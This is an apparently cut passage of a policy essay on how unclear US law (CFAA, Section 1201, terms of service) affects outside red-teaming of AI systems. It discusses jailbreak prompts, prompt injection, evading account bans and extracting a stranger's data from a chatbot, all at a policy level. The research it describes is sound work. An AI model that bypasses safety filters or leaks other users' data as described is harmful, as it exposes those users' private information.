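# Legal Clarity for AI Trustworthiness Research and Its Effect on Security

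## What AI trustworthiness research is and which rules govern it

AI trustworthiness research is the testing of AI systems for faults that make them unsafe to rely on, including security holes, bias, dangerous answers and leaks of private data. Companies test their own systems, but academics, security firms and hobbyists do much of the work. These outsiders probe chatbots and image generators through the same websites that paying customers use, often without asking permission. The main US laws that bear on this work date from 1986 and 1998 and were not written with chatbots in mind.

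A researcher might want to know whether a chatbot will reveal one customer's data to another. The researcher buys a subscription and sends several hundred prompts meant to make the model repeat text from strangers' conversations. The company's filters flag the prompts, and the company closes the account. The researcher opens another under a new email address and tries again, and the chatbot prints a stranger's name, phone number and half of a medical question. The company would presumably want to know about this fault, but in finding it the researcher has broken the company's terms, evaded a ban and taken a stranger's data from someone else's computer. A prosecutor, a copyright owner and the company's own lawyers could each pursue the researcher under different rules.

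### Trustworthiness and security

Security research has the narrower aim of finding weaknesses that would let someone break into a system, damage it or take data from it. Examples include finding that a chatbot's login page lets an attacker take over accounts, and showing that a hidden instruction on a web page can make an AI assistant forward its user's email. Checking whether a tenant-screening model ranks applicants differently by race is not security research, and neither is measuring how often an image generator makes sexual pictures of real people. The chatbot leak falls into both categories because someone gets data they have no right to, and because the product fails to protect its users' privacy, which would matter even if no attacker ever tried to take the data.

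The distinction matters because lawmakers and companies built the existing protections around security. HackerOne, which connects organizations with outside testers, told the Justice Department in its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) that the department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research may not cover tests for bias, toxic content and misinformation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that companies' disclosure policies, which set out what outsiders may test and how to report what they find, generally don't cover these problems either.

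The word "trustworthiness" entered this debate in 2024, during a request for an exemption from copyright law. The original petition covered only bias in generative models. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that works on security testing law, widened the request to research on "alignment". A group of academics then suggested "trustworthiness" instead, as "a more commonly used and more broadly defined term", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Harley Geiger, the council's founder, said at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) that "alignment", which roughly means keeping AI consistent with social norms, could have worked, but standards bodies had already settled on "trustworthiness". According to the *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, which gives the list used by the National Institute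 of Standards and Technology, a trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy and fair.

A list that long covers a wide range of research. Geiger argued that an image model that reproduces copyrighted pictures against its designers' intent fails on reliability, so testing for infringement counts too. Michael Ayers, counsel for the body that licenses Blu-ray copy protection, asked whether the request would cover a disc player whose AI picture-sharpening tool treated faces of different races differently. Geiger called that a terrific example of the research the council had in mind. Steven Englund, who represented film, music, games and news associations, complained that the proposed text covered "any software under the sun". The objection has some force, because a court may be unsure which machines a term covers even when engineers agree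 on what it means.

### Good faith, red teaming and authorization

Proposals to protect testers all set limits, usually by requiring good faith. The usual definition comes from the Justice Department in 2022. The tester's sole purpose must be to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and the results must go mainly toward security or safety. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes this definition and extends it beyond security to any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally disallows. HackerOne lists extortion and copying large volumes of data as conduct that falls outside good faith.

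The definition still leaves hard cases because it sets no numerical limit on how much data a researcher may collect. A researcher who stops at the first stranger's phone number and reports the leak appears safe under this wording. It is less clear whether the wording protects one who collects ten thousand numbers to show how large the leak is, though that researcher may have the same motive.

Much of this testing is called red teaming, which means acting as an adversary or a careless user would to make a system fail. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* traces the term to Cold War exercises in which a red team played the enemy. Computer security borrowed the term, and AI developers took it from computer security. A red team in the older sense attacks with the target's permission, and NTIA still describes AI red teaming as often done in collaboration with developers, but Longpre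 and colleagues use the term for outsiders who may or may not have consent.

Consent, which lawyers call authorization, is permission from a system's owner or operator to use it in a given way. A hired red team has written permission, while a chatbot researcher has only what the terms of service grant to all customers. Morgan Reed, president of the software trade group ACT, argued the developers' side at the U.S. Copyright Office hearing. He said that a company sees a tester who does not contact it first as "a potentially malicious hacker", and that a security team that failed to block such a person would be neglecting its job. Reed thought a phone call or an email could solve many of these problems. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, replied that thousands of researchers cannot all arrange permission with companies that have one or two people to answer them. Both points seem right,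 so the dispute turned to what the law should do when a researcher has not contacted the company.

### Three layers of rules

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main federal criminal law on computer access. It forbids people to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorization or by exceeding the authorization they have. Congress did not define "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not by misusing legitimate access. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put something off limits or whether a technical barrier is required. This leaves the legal risk uncertain for a researcher who returns under a new name after a ban.

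Copyright law also applies to this research. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, forbids people to bypass technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Because the section protects the lock itself, a person can violate it without copying anything. It is less clear what counts as a lock. Geiger argued that a researcher who opens a new account after a ban has bypassed one. David Taylor, counsel for the body that licenses DVD copy protection, answered that bypassing a password means breaking it by brute force. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in October 2024 that opening a new account with valid credentials is not circumvention.

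The last layer is contract. Customers accept terms of service to use a product, and those terms may limit each person to one account or forbid attempts to get around safety filters. These terms also bear on criminal law. *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), by the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, points out that terms of service confer authorization and are not a technical lock. A company that writes narrow terms may therefore also narrow what counts as lawful access, depending on how courts resolve the question *Van Buren* left open.

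| Layer | Who can enforce it | What the researcher risks |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-access law (CFAA) | Federal prosecutors; private parties with a qualifying loss, usually at least $5,000 in a year | Up to one year in prison for a basic first offense of obtaining information, and up to five if the motive was financial gain, the access furthered another crime or civil wrong, or the information was worth more than $5,000; damages in a civil suit |
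| Copyright law on technical locks (Section 1201) | Anyone the bypass injures; federal prosecutors, if the act was willful and for profit | Actual damages, or $200 to $2,500 for each act; for a first criminal offense, up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine |
| Contract (terms of service) | The company | A closed account, lost subscription fees, a suit for damages |

Every US state also has a computer-crime statute of its own, so a federal decision not to prosecute does not end the matter.

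The penalties at the bottom of the table are the mildest, and evidence from 2024 suggests that they are the ones researchers actually face. The image company Midjourney banned a user who had shown that its model readily produced copyrighted images. It also banned the accounts that the user opened afterward and kept the fees. It added a warning to its terms that it might "collect that money from You" if a user's infringement cost it money. The U.S. Copyright Office found no sign that the company had threatened or brought a Section 1201 claim over the new accounts.

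### Four kinds of protection

People on all sides of this subject use "legal protection" to mean at least four different things without distinguishing them, and a researcher who mistakes one for another can end up exposed to legal risk.

The most complete protection is a definition that leaves the activity outside the offense, so no exemption is needed. The Copyright Office's conclusions about new accounts and jailbreak prompts, which get a model to produce what its developer tried to prevent, work this way. But the Office's reading does not bind courts, and NTIA disagreed in part, saying that a prompt that extracts a model's confidential instructions can count as circumvention. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the benefit only as possible grounds for a researcher to respond to a threatened lawsuit.

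A statutory defense, or an exemption made under a statute, instead excuses conduct that would otherwise break the rule, provided the person meets stated conditions. Security researchers have had such an exemption from Section 1201 since 2015, granted for three years at a time. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption through October 2030 except the one on medical device repair. The security research exemption covers only Section 1201. The text that the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers proposed for AI testing was modeled on it, and likewise provided that a researcher who qualified could still face liability under the CFAA.

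In a charging policy, the Justice Department instructs its prosecutors when to decline a case, but the law does not change. A company can still sue, a state can still prosecute, and a later administration can withdraw the policy.

Finally, a company can promise not to sue people who test its product under stated conditions. The promise binds only that company. It also may not stop the company's automated systems from closing the researcher's account, so Longpre and colleagues ask for a "technical safe harbor" against suspensions alongside the legal one. A promise not to sue does not by itself protect the researcher from prosecution. A statement that the company authorizes the testing gives more protection, because the CFAA offense depends on a lack of authorization.

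### Clear rules and permissive rules

Advocates for researchers usually ask for legal clarity, by which they usually mean permission, but a clear law can also prohibit research. A law that plainly forbade anyone to send a hostile prompt to a commercial chatbot would remove all doubt, but it would also end most outside testing. A vague rule that nobody enforces may in practice leave researchers more freedom than a precise one.

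In its advice on the copyright request, NTIA (2024) asked the Copyright Office either to state that the researchers' methods fall outside Section 1201 or, if they fall inside, to grant the exemption, because the ambiguity itself burdened research. Geiger had made a similar plea at the hearing, asking the Office to say so in writing if jailbreak prompts do not violate the section. The Office refused the exemption but, in explaining why, said roughly that such prompts do not violate it. Researchers therefore got a clearer rule in their favor, though not the exemption they had asked for. The Office also worried that granting an exemption could do harm by implying that similar work without one was illegal.

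The distinction between prohibition and legal uncertainty matters most in contracts. Longpre and colleagues report that leading companies' terms prohibit independent evaluation of most sensitive model flaws. Researchers bound by such terms face a ban, with little uncertainty about it. At the U.S. Copyright Office hearing, Englund argued that if fear of breaking a service's terms stops projects, "nothing else is going to matter", because the Office cannot release anyone from a contract. Longpre replied that the researchers' open letter also mentioned fear of legal reprisal. Some of what researchers call legal uncertainty is probably contractual prohibition, which clearer drafting would not remove.

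The claim that unclear rules damage security is therefore specifically about legal uncertainty, and it has two parts: researchers who cannot tell what the law allows do less testing, and systems that are tested less are less secure. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, writes that the lack of clear protection may deter independent testing, and that such testing is "crucial for the long-term resilience of the digital ecosystem". HackerOne (2025) told the White House science office that legal clarity would let researchers test "without fear of repercussions". The company earns its revenue from outside testing, so it has a financial interest in the question but is also unusually well placed to observe the researchers concerned.

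Either part could be true without the other. Researchers might hold back while a company's own staff find the same security flaws. Or outside testing might matter a great deal, but researchers might continue anyway, as the banned Midjourney user did by finishing the project on new accounts. The claim also fits the law awkwardly, because research into bias and harmful output has the least protection, and a drop in that work does not in itself make a system easier to break into. Legal doubt about that work harms security only if it also keeps researchers from finding security flaws, either because the same prompts expose both kinds of fault, as in the chatbot leak, or because a researcher cannot know before the test which kind will turn up.

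## Whether unclear rules reduce testing, and whether less testing harms security

### How doubt about the law stops a test

A researcher who tests someone else's AI system bears all the legal risk but gets only a small part of the benefit. If the test exposes a leak of customer data, most of the benefit goes to customers who will never hear about it, and some goes to the company, which can fix the leak before a thief finds it. The researcher gets a publication and perhaps a reward. Defending against a lawsuit costs the researcher money even when the claim fails, so a test that would benefit the public can be too risky for the researcher to run.

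An example with invented numbers shows how doubt about the law can affect a researcher's decision to run a test. Suppose a researcher is considering testing a chatbot for the kind of data leak described earlier. The finished work is worth $5,000 to the researcher and costs $2,000 in time and subscription fees, for a net gain of $3,000. The test has a one-in-four chance of finding a leak, and fixing the leak would spare the public $200,000 of harm, so the expected public benefit is $50,000. A lawsuit would cost the researcher $100,000. The chance of a suit is 1% if the law clearly permits the test, because the company then has little reason to sue, and 9% if the law clearly forbids it. A researcher who thinks the two readings of the law are equally likely faces a 5% chance.

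| What the researcher believes (invented numbers) | Chance of a lawsuit | Expected legal cost | Expected result for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law permits the test | 1% | $1,000 | Gain of $2,000 |
| Either reading is equally likely | 5% | $5,000 | Loss of $2,000 |
| The law forbids the test | 9% | $9,000 | Loss of $6,000 |

The researcher will not run this test if the chance of a lawsuit is above 3%, because the expected loss, at more than 3% of $100,000, would exceed the $3,000 the test is worth. A researcher who is unsure of the law therefore drops the project, even though there is an even chance that the law permits it. Legal advice may not change this. A favorable opinion would be worth $2,000, and there is an even chance of getting one, so the researcher should pay at most $1,000 for advice. If a lawyer charges $1,500, the researcher is better off dropping the project.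 Where courts have not ruled, a lawyer may be unable to settle the question at any price.

People are probably more cautious than this arithmetic implies, because a $100,000 bill could bankrupt a student, though a security firm with its own lawyers could absorb it.

Unclear rules are less likely to deter attackers. Someone who plans to sell stolen records already risks prison for the theft, and often hides behind a false name or works from another country. Doubt about whether a second account breaks a contract adds almost nothing to that risk. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, quote a researcher who said that terms of service do not stop real adversaries. Researchers are also easier to find. Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, report that 74% of the security researchers they surveyed put their names on what they publish.

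Legal uncertainty can restrain attackers as well as defenders. Broadly worded laws let prosecutors charge intruders whose methods Congress did not foresee, and uncertainty about what is legal may deter curious people from copying data they have no right to. But it is likely to deter researchers much more than determined criminals.

### Evidence that researchers hold back

Opponents of new protections have long said that this account rests on anecdotes. In the copyright proceeding that led to the 2015 exemption for security research, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the exemption's supporters had "put very little in the record" to show that researchers were declining to test. It added that almost all software companies already had processes for working with outsiders. In 2017, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues examined both claims in *Quantifying the Pressure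 of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*.

To check the claim about companies, four established researchers, two at universities and two independent, wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software asking to test one product from each. The team left 22 companies out of the analysis, 16 because it could not confirm that the request had arrived and six because the exchange did not follow the study's protocol. Of the other 53 companies, 15 agreed, five refused, ten began a conversation that ended without a decision and 23 never answered. The academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independents from two of 20. Only two of the 15 companies that agreed set no conditions, and four companies wanted editorial control over the published findings.

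At the 2024 copyright hearing, Morgan Reed suggested that a phone call or an email could solve many of these problems. In the study, email alone mostly failed, especially for people without university backing. The study could not test phone calls because its protocol allowed only written contact, and most of the six discarded exchanges broke down over a company's request for a call. Reed's approach might have won a few more grants, but it would not have helped with the companies that never replied.

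To check the claim about researchers, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited 1,369 participants in security mailing lists to take a survey, and 110 completed it. To avoid leading respondents, the survey listed legal concerns among five possible reasons for not studying a product, along with low popularity, missing data, lack of computing power and the time required. Just over 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them to drop a product as a target. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with that reason as with the others. About half had ever feared legal action, and 53% of those, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample, said the fear had stopped or changed a project. About 22% had received a legal threat, and two people had been defendants in court. One respondent wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade", referring to a vulnerability they had found and never reported.

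People often cite an older and larger survey for the same point, but its question about legal threats covered only reporting flaws that researchers had already found. A working group convened by the telecommunications agency published NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* in 2016, with answers from 414 researchers in 51 countries. Sixty percent said that a possible legal threat made them hesitate to report a flaw, though they could select as many reasons as they liked. Ninety-two percent said that they generally report flaws to the vendor or through an intermediary, and only 4% typically kept them to themselves. The working group concluded that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se", though it might push some researchers away from their usual practice. Poor communication also affected disclosure, with more than a quarter having published a flaw after a deadline for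 the vendor's response had passed.

Two studies from 2026 suggest the worry has persisted. In one, Doe and Whittaker, journalists who cover security, surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 other journalists. Among the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. Of all respondents who had received one, 63% did not retract or change their work. Threats from criminals had less effect, since 85% of the researchers who received them changed nothing. A lawsuit may be more credible than a death threat from a stranger, and in some cases an employer decided to retract the work. Across the sample, 44% said fear of threats had affected their work, but that figure combines fear of lawyers with fear of criminals.

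For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. Participants described abandoned projects, canceled talks and what Park and Thomas call stockpiling, in which a researcher keeps a flaw secret for fear of the consequences. Stockpiled flaws can leave the public worse off than if nobody had looked for them, because someone may steal or buy them. According to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by the advocacy group disclose.io, three participants said that strangers had offered large sums for their unreported flaws and their silence. Other participants continued their research despite the risk. The interviews show how deterrence works, but they can't establish how common it is because Park and Thomas chose people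 who had already faced legal trouble.

### What self-reported fear can show

None of these studies used a random sample. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about legal threats, which would exaggerate the problem. The surveys would also miss part of it, because people who left the field over such threats are unlikely to answer. Answers also depend on memory and on how the questions are worded. In the survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had made them drop a target.

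Security researchers who avoid one company's products usually have others to study, so a dropped target does not necessarily reduce total testing. One respondent in 2017 described avoiding companies that threaten researchers. If many researchers do this, the amount of testing might hardly change, but the companies most hostile to outsiders would be tested least. That could still harm security, because nothing suggests that those companies write safer software.

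Clearer rules may not restore all the lost testing, because people may fear a lawsuit even when they have no doubt about the law. A contract may plainly forbid the test, or a rich company may make even a hopeless claim expensive to fight. Pisaniello and colleagues report that Park and Thomas's participants named contract law far more often than any other legal risk, including the CFAA and copyright law, and some of the contracts they face restrict testing outright. But one lawyer told Park and Thomas that companies often back down as soon as a researcher has a lawyer, which suggests that some threats work mainly because the people threatened cannot judge whether the claims have merit. Clear rules would weaken those threats. No survey so far separates testing lost to unclear law from testing lost for other legal reasons, so the share due to unclear law is unknown.

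### AI researchers and the move to downloadable models

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers these questions. The nearest substitute is a 2024 open letter asking companies to protect outside testers, which more than 350 researchers and advocates signed, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The signatures show support for a safe harbor but are little evidence of how many signers gave up a project. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a review of five AI providers' contracts, lists interviews with affected researchers as future work.

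One recent paper does record a test that its team gave up. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied how the wording of instructions changes what red teams find. The team asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, which customers can use only through the company's service. No company replied, so the team ran all 22,500 attacks of its main experiment on five open-weight models instead. Anyone can download the weights of these models (the numbers that determine their behavior), and their licenses allow adversarial testing. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues met a similar silence in 2017, but here the researchers treated it as a refusal. A team with a different view of the law, or less concern for consent, might have gone ahead.

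The same paper contains good evidence that research has not stopped in general. Feffer and colleagues found 228 published examples of AI red teaming with instructions they could analyze, 38 by people and 190 automated. Jailbreaking has become an ordinary academic subject. Researchers may have concluded from experience that the legal risk is small. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reported no known case of a model's creator suing to enforce its responsible-use terms, even against evident misuse, though it predicted that such suits would come. A count of published papers cannot rule out deterrence because it omits abandoned projects, but it does show that a great deal of work continues despite any deterrence.

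Much of that work uses open-weight models, and the law is only one reason. A downloaded model costs less to query at scale, stays the same over time, and lets researchers inspect its internals. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), a study of how reasoning models handle private data, covers only open models, in part because many closed ones do not show their reasoning. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluation research because outsiders know too little about them to trust a comparison. Researchers with these concerns would choose open models even if companies promised not to sue.

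Findings about open models do not always hold for closed ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) measured how often 72 models violated safety requirements when controlling a robot that attends to patients. The median rate was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 proprietary ones. Feffer and colleagues had authority to test only one proprietary model family, and they also found it harder to break than their open models. A researcher who tests only open models could overstate how often a commercial product gives dangerous answers. Still, the robot study included 26 proprietary models, so the barrier to testing them is far from complete.

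Researchers cannot learn from a downloaded model how the service around it behaves. A commercial chatbot passes each message through filters, adds hidden instructions and may connect to a customer's files or email. The leak in the earlier example, in which a chatbot printed a stranger's phone number, would never appear in a downloaded copy, because the copy has no other customers. Researchers also cannot use a downloaded copy to test account security or how the service handles past conversations. They can still use open models to study bias and harmful answers, but the parts of a product that hold other people's data exist only on the company's computers, where testing carries the greatest legal risk.

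Stanford HAI notes that several AI companies pay outsiders who find security flaws, though few encourage broader safety research. A researcher who suspects a data leak may therefore have permission to investigate it, if the program's rules cover leaks from the model itself. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) warns that the protections in such programs may still be too weak to stop legal risk from discouraging research.

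### What happens when organizations invite testing

Even if unclear rules reduce testing, security suffers only if the lost tests would have found flaws that nobody else would have fixed in time. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues write that outsiders find the vast majority of critical vulnerabilities, but they base this on a quick look at the data. They also cite an estimate by the research organization RAND that a flaw unknown to the vendor lasts 6.9 years on average, long enough for many attackers to use it. The contrary view, which they trace to the security researcher Eric Rescorla, is that finding flaws may do little good if defect rates stay high, because attackers can use the many flaws that remain.

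The US government has run something close to a large trial of clearer rules for security testing. In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which required civilian federal agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies. Each agency had to promise not to pursue legal action against people who tested its systems in good faith. Agencies also had to extend their policies over time to every system reachable from the internet. In July 2021 CISA added a shared website where researchers could find the policies and submit reports, which a contractor sorted.

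By the end of 2022, researchers had sent 4,091 separate submissions through the site, according to CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023). The contractor confirmed 1,330 of them and rated 274 of those critical or severe. Agencies fixed 1,119, in 38 days on average. In 2023 there were 7,058 submissions, of which 1,094 were valid and 872 led to fixes, according to CISA figures reported by The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. Some reports revealed flaws of kinds that attackers were already exploiting and that the agencies' own scanning tools had missed. Those reports are the best evidence here that outside researchers add something to the agencies' own checks.

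CISA also compared agencies before and after they joined the site. In the quarter before joining, the average agency received three reports, one of them valid; in the quarter after, it received 70, 16 of them valid. This increase doesn't measure the effect of the legal promise, because the order already bound these agencies before they joined. The Department of Labor had its own policy, but it attracted hardly any researchers until the department joined the site. A promise not to sue apparently brought in little testing when few people knew about it and there was no easy way to send a report. Publicity and an easier way to send reports may account for most of the rise.

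The counts also cover only repairs. CISA estimated that a single breach through one of the repaired flaws could have cost $4.35 million, but that figure is an industry average and doesn't show how many breaches the program prevented. It would be more persuasive to count attacks before and after the policy took effect and compare the change with that at similar organizations without a policy.

*Does the Outsider Help?* finds that companies' adoption of bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, increased the number of data breaches, with the effect depending on how averse to risk the company was. It suggests that bounties draw malicious hackers as well as helpful ones. But a company may also start a bounty because attacks on it are already rising, or discover breaches it would once have missed because more people are examining its systems. Bounties also differ from clearer laws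 because they advertise a target and offer money. The finding is a reason to doubt that more outside attention always makes a system safer, but it is weak evidence about the effect of legal clarity.

Nearly all this evidence concerns conventional software. An agency can usually fix a flaw in a website with a patch, and anyone can check that the fix worked. Fixing a chatbot that gives biased or dangerous answers may require retraining the model or adding a filter, and the same fault can return when a user words the prompt differently. The federal results therefore support outside testing of an AI company's login pages and data stores more strongly than outside testing of its model's behavior.

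### Poor reports and the people who must read them

Developers object to inviting more testing because every report takes time to review, and a language model can now write a convincing account of a flaw that does not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a free and widely used data-transfer tool, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI-written junk, and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a genuine vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

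Low-quality reports predate these tools. About two-thirds of the submissions to the federal site through 2022 did not qualify as valid, and most of those submissions arrived before chatbots were in common use. In 2023 the share rose to about 85%. Markovich and Kretschmer (2025) studied programs on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, and argue that opening a program to everyone may attract more people but can also lower the quality of reports.

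The flood of reports in the curl case, however, is hard to attribute to legal permission. Because curl is open-source software, people may already download it and test their own copies without asking. The law was about as clear as it can be, so legal doubt had not been holding reports back. A person who asks a chatbot to invent a flaw also never touches anyone's system, and so runs no risk under a computer-access law. Doubt about that law therefore discourages careful researchers who would run a test, but not people who skip it. The money on offer and the ease of writing a report seem to explain the flood better.

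Organizations can also limit the burden without threatening anyone. They can require a working demonstration before a human reads a report, pay a service to do the first check, as CISA does, or invite only selected testers. In one bounty program, the Department of Homeland Security invited 726 vetted researchers, who found 235 vulnerabilities, 40 of them critical, for $329,900 in rewards. CISA says that few of the reports needed filtering. But this approach excludes unknown researchers, the group that had the most trouble getting permission in 2017. Reports prepared with AI can still be useful. In autumn 2025, Stenberg's team fixed dozens of bugs from a list that a researcher had compiled with AI tools and then checked.

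Good reports can overwhelm maintainers too. Anthropic reported finding 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and *Above the Parapets* says maintainers had patched only 97 when the paper was written. Filters do not reduce a backlog of genuine flaws. If AI systems can find flaws at that rate, a project loses less when one human researcher stays away, at least for faults that appear in source code anyone can read. A company that runs a closed chatbot can use the same tools on its own systems, but outsiders cannot check whether it has unless they are free to test the live service.

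## The 2024 request for a copyright exemption

In 2023, people who wanted outsiders to be free to test live AI services asked the U.S. Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201, the ban on bypassing technical locks. An official denied the request in October 2024 but also concluded that the testing they described probably did not violate Section 1201.

### How the ban and its exemptions work

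Congress passed Section 1201 because people can copy digital works perfectly and spread them fast, and it wanted copyright owners to be able to sell such works behind technical locks. Circumventing a lock means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, removing, disabling or weakening the lock, without the copyright owner's authority. The ban on circumvention applies only to locks that control access to a copyrighted work. A lock does this if, in normal operation, a person must supply information or apply a process, with the owner's authority, to get at the work.

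A film on DVD easily fits this definition. The studio encrypts the film, and licensed players hold the keys. Someone who decrypts the disc with other software circumvents the lock. Unless an exemption applies, this is illegal even if they own the disc and want only a short clip to criticize. A chatbot fits less well. Its login page requires a password, which is plainly information. But a filter that blocks questions about explosives requires nothing of the user and lets most other questions through, and a person who gets past it may not reach any copyrighted work.

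Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the statute, including ones for encryption research and security testing. It also created a review every three years so that officials could temporarily lift the ban where digital locks were blocking lawful uses. Anyone may petition for an exemption. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, collects comments, holds hearings, consults NTIA and sends a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the rule. Since 2018, supporters of an existing exemption have been able to renew it with a short petition if nobody meaningfully opposes it. Changing the exemption's wording requires a new petition and the full process.

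Even a successful petitioner gets limited relief. The Librarian cannot permit anyone to distribute tools for breaking digital locks, so a researcher who is allowed to bypass a lock may still have no right to give colleagues the program that does it. The Librarian also cannot release anyone from a contract or from computer-crime law.

Petitioners must prove from the record as a whole that, more likely than not, some of the works are under copyright, the planned uses would not infringe, and the ban itself is harming those uses or will do so within three years. Isolated cases and mere inconvenience do not count as harm. A petitioner also loses if it is unclear whether a use is fair.

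These rules work better for people whom the law clearly blocks than for people who cannot tell whether it does. A researcher who says that the section might forbid a test gives the Register a reason to refuse, because the researcher needs no exemption if the section does not forbid the test. To win, AI researchers had to argue that their own methods circumvented locks, as Geiger did about new accounts. This was risky because, if the Register had agreed but refused the exemption for another reason, a company could have quoted the Register in a lawsuit.

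### The security exemption as a model

Security researchers had already been through this process several times. In 2015, the Librarian let them bypass locks on consumer devices, cars and some medical devices in a controlled setting. The 2018 version dropped the list of devices and added computer systems and networks whose owner or operator authorizes the testing. The U.S. Copyright Office (2021) considered security research again as one of 17 proposed classes. Under that year's version, researchers no longer lose the exemption if their work breaks another law. The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024.

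The exemption works well for someone who buys a car and decrypts its software to look for security flaws, but it helps much less with testing a chatbot, which runs on the company's computers. It also covers only security flaws, and HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council feared that a court would not treat racial discrimination by a housing or lending model as a security flaw.

### How the request grew

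Jonathan Weiss, who filed the original petition on bias, wanted researchers to be able to bypass access controls and share their methods, but he proposed no regulatory wording. In October 2023 the Copyright Office requested comments on his proposal as one of seven for new or expanded exemptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Starts Rulemaking on New AI, Repair Exemptions* (2023). Weiss did not speak at the hearing, and others argued for the exemption in his place.

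HackerOne and OpenPolicy, a technology policy firm, joined the Hacking Policy Council in widening the request beyond bias. The council and OpenPolicy also wanted the exemption to cover AI systems that do not generate text or pictures. A group of academics, including Shayne Longpre, agreed because most AI systems are non-generative and can be just as biased. Weiss endorsed the additions.

The council's proposed text would have let researchers bypass locks on computer programs, on any device or network "on which an AI system operates", solely for good-faith trustworthiness research. Researchers would have needed to acquire the device lawfully or have authorization from the system's owner or operator. The council took that condition from the security exemption, and it nearly defeated the proposal's purpose, because the researchers in the record were testing services whose operators had not agreed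 to the testing. The U.S. Copyright Office pointed out that an exemption for authorized testing of those services would be unnecessary.

NTIA saw the same problem and proposed the council's text without the condition. The Register answered that this would be a dramatic expansion, since past exemptions covered works and devices that people had lawful access to. She would have had to consider abuse, the cost of researchers' computing, and whether companies could still afford to offer free or cheap services. Automated testing does carry such a cost, since on a commercial service someone would have had to pay for a reply to each of Feffer and colleagues' 22,500 attacks.

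The request had support elsewhere in government. John T. Lynch Jr., chief of the Justice Department's computer crime section, wrote to the Office on April 15, 2024, two days before the hearing on the AI request. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wrote on May 24. Both stressed the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI systems. The Register agreed that the research was valuable but could not recommend an exemption on that basis alone, because the statute required proof that Section 1201 was causing harm.

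NTIA tried to supply that link. It credited academics who said that Section 1201 discouraged them independently of the risk of losing an account. It also argued that a contractual ban does not make an exemption pointless, because breaking a contract may cost less than violating the section. If a court counted each of 500 jailbreak prompts as a separate act, statutory damages would be between $100,000 and $1.25 million, which might well deter a researcher willing to lose a $20 subscription.

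### The opponents' case

The opponents were the trade group ACT; the DVD Copy Control Association and AACS LA, which license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and the Joint Creators, the entertainment and news coalition that Englund represented. No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name.

They objected first to the breadth of the request. ACT warned of damage to "all software markets" and said that exemptions should not rest on unusual cases or hypotheticals. The disc licensors noted that manufacturers were building AI into players and televisions, so an exemption for any device that runs an AI system could cover the machines that keep films encrypted, and tools made for bias research could help people pirate films. The licensors opposed the request only to the extent that it covered such equipment. Englund added that the text was not limited to noncommercial users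 and might let people use any creative works they found after getting into a system.

The Joint Creators also objected that supporters had not named the specific measures protecting AI models or explained how researchers would get around them. The disc licensors argued that getting past a safety filter gives a person no more access to the underlying software than any other user has. They said the obstacle for researchers was contracts.

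Finally, the opponents thought the copyright review was the wrong place to settle the matter, because Congress and federal agencies were already working on rules for AI. The Joint Creators did not want the review to become a "back-door mechanism to create new law". This objection has force because the Office has no particular expertise in racial bias or dangerous medical advice, but it would have been stronger if Congress had been close to acting.

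### Why the Register refused

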